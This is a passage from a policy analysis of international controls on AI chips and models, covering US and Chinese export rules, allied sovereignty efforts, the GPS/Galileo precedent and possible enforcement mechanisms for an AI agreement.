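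As an example, Trager and colleagues describe how members might require licenses for data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Operators would have to turn away unlicensed AI companies and report customers who use advanced models for high-risk purposes. The reporting duty would help against attacks on power grids, but it would miss an attacker using his own 18 chips. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a certified state could still use its own military models to attack a grid.

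Other proposals would regulate computing power more strictly. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, published a draft treaty that would put any cluster stronger than 16 H100s under international monitoring. That limit would cover the 18 chips needed to run Kimi K3, but inspectors would also have to monitor a huge number of ordinary businesses. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) puts more weight on rewards. It proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that join them, and keep chips from those that refuse. The plan is modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology in return for promises of peaceful use. Such rewards can increase what a state is able to do if it later stops complying.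 Atoms for Peace won the cooperation of many governments, but it also gave some of them, including India, knowledge and materials that later helped a weapons programme.

### Whose interests the controls serve

Many governments suspect that such controls mainly protect the lead of the states that supply chips and models. The November rule gives them some evidence, because in Malaysia and the other four listed countries it exempts companies with American headquarters but not their local competitors. The exemption gives Amazon and Microsoft an advantage even over a Malaysian cloud company that has never broken a rule, though BIS may reasonably think that American companies are easier to supervise.

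The order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 did more damage among allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries. They were using the models for the kind of work that a prohibition on grid attacks is meant to protect.

RUSI describes plans for more independence. The European Commission has proposed support for European AI tools and infrastructure, and a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, plans a "fully sovereign" advanced model. Singapore's national programme has built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some of these efforts predate the June order. Latin America's Latam-GPT, for example, dates from February. RUSI doubts that such projects will make anyone fully independent. The order seems to have strengthened existing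 plans, but its effect on what governments spend or buy isn't yet visible.

Satellite navigation suggests that such plans can outlast the dispute that prompted them. During the 1990s the US military deliberately degraded the free civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS), so receivers could be off by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, and American officials argued that Europe didn't need its own system. European governments approved one anyway, Galileo, in 2002, partly because the United States could still degrade or deny the GPS signal in a crisis. In 2007 the United States announced that its next satellites would lack the equipment to degrade the civilian signal. By then Europe was committed to Galileo, which began operating in 2016. China, which had invested in Galileo but was excluded from sensitive parts of it, completed its own global system in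 2020.

Clinton's assurance didn't satisfy Europe because a later president could reverse it. The 2007 decision was much more convincing because it removed the means of breaking the promise, but it came too late. The main loss for the United States was leverage, while the new systems did ordinary users no harm. Washington and Brussels agreed in 2004 to make their signals compatible, and most phones now use several systems at once.

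The comparison fits chips better than models. Building a competitive chip industry, like building Galileo, takes many years and a great deal of money, so suppliers can keep their leverage for some time. But a country that loses access to a hosted model can download a rough equivalent within months. Chinese leaders wanted their own chip industry long before the American controls of 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy.

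### China's objections and its own controls

China rejected the November rule at once. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying its law to business between other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries said the rule went against what the two countries' leaders had agreed. That complaint matters for a future prohibition because Beijing may treat chip controls as a breach of the relationship in which Washington wants to negotiate limits on AI.

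China uses similar tools. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added personalised recommendation algorithms and several speech technologies to its list of restricted exports. TikTok's Chinese owner then needed Beijing's permission to sell the app's algorithm abroad. China's Export Control Law, which took effect that December, also lets it retaliate against any country it thinks is abusing export controls.

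China's export controls can also apply beyond its borders. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would review applications case by case if the goods were for advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. The following month, China suspended these rules for a year as part of a trade truce. In January 2026 its commerce ministry said it would investigate whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded by Chinese engineers and now based in Singapore, complied with China's export laws.

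So Beijing seems to object to the United States applying end-use controls to Chinese companies, not to such controls in principle. This leaves some room for an agreement, since both governments have officials who know how to write and administer these rules. But both have used export controls as bargaining chips in trade disputes, which makes it hard for anyone else to believe that a cut-off is really a response to a prohibited use.

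### Terms that other states might accept

The same tools might be acceptable if the rules applied equally to suppliers and customers and the criteria for a breach were public. RUSI contrasts the American arrangement for seeing new models before release, which uses a classified threshold, with the European Union's AI Office, whose powers to demand information and evaluate models are set out in a published law. Companies can read that law and challenge decisions made under it.

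An accused state should also get notice and a chance to reply before it loses access. Anthropic's customers got no notice in June. An agreement could allow immediate suspension of the accounts or companies involved in an attack, but require perhaps 30 days' notice before any measure against a whole country. Hospitals and grid operators would keep their access throughout, because cutting off a utility's defenders to punish its government would make the utility easier to attack.

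Compliant states would want a guarantee of access that lasts longer than one administration, but companies can offer only a weak one. After the trade disputes of 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services there. A lawsuit could take months, while the June order took effect immediately. The closest equivalent to the GPS decision of 2007 would be to let a compliant state hold a model's weights in its own data centre, where the supplier couldn't switch them off. But this would make the weights easier to steal and remove the main penalty for a later breach.

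A possible compromise comes from the machine-tool trade, where a manufacturer can refuse parts and repairs but the machine keeps working. A state would keep its copy of a model in a data centre secured to an agreed standard. If it were proven to have broken the rules, it could go on using that version but would not receive later ones. Because models become outdated quickly, the state would be at a disadvantage within a year, but none of its systems would shut down overnight. This would suit ordinary models better than the few that are very good at breaking into computers, because a supplier would probably insist on being able to end access to those.

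Suppliers would have to give up some freedom of action, and the United States might not agree to that. But other states have leverage too. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, and the European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people. If these governments made their cooperation conditional on common criteria and a right of appeal, the United States would have a practical reason to consider both.

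### Who decides that a breach occurred

The UN Security Council could impose sanctions that bind every country, as it did on Iran from 2006 after the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to it. But the United States and China, which have the strongest AI models, can both veto its decisions, including any against themselves.

Decisions by consensus have a similar weakness. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 because of its invasion of Ukraine, but members didn't agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia. Blacklisting would have had much greater economic effects. Trager and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI than for aviation or nuclear energy, because the great powers have less in common. A state might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets, for example. Trager and colleagues consider reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI,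 as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, or setting up the organisation outside the UN.

A majority vote can bypass a veto. In 2017 Russia blocked the renewal of a UN investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention then voted, by 82 to 24, to let the treaty's own organisation identify those responsible. Its investigators blamed Syria's air force, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. The finding was credible and public, but losing its vote in The Hague did the Syrian government very little harm.

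The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a stronger enforcement mechanism. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but could not veto the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the step invalid and refused to recognise it.

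An agreement on AI could combine the two ideas. Technical investigators would publish a finding based on providers' records and other evidence. Thirty days later, the offender's chip licenses and access to new models would lapse unless two-thirds of the members voted to keep them. This could work against a country that imports its chips and models from several members. It would have much less effect on the United States or China, because each has its own models and could persuade friendly states to keep trading. Either government would also probably demand an exemption or a veto before joining.
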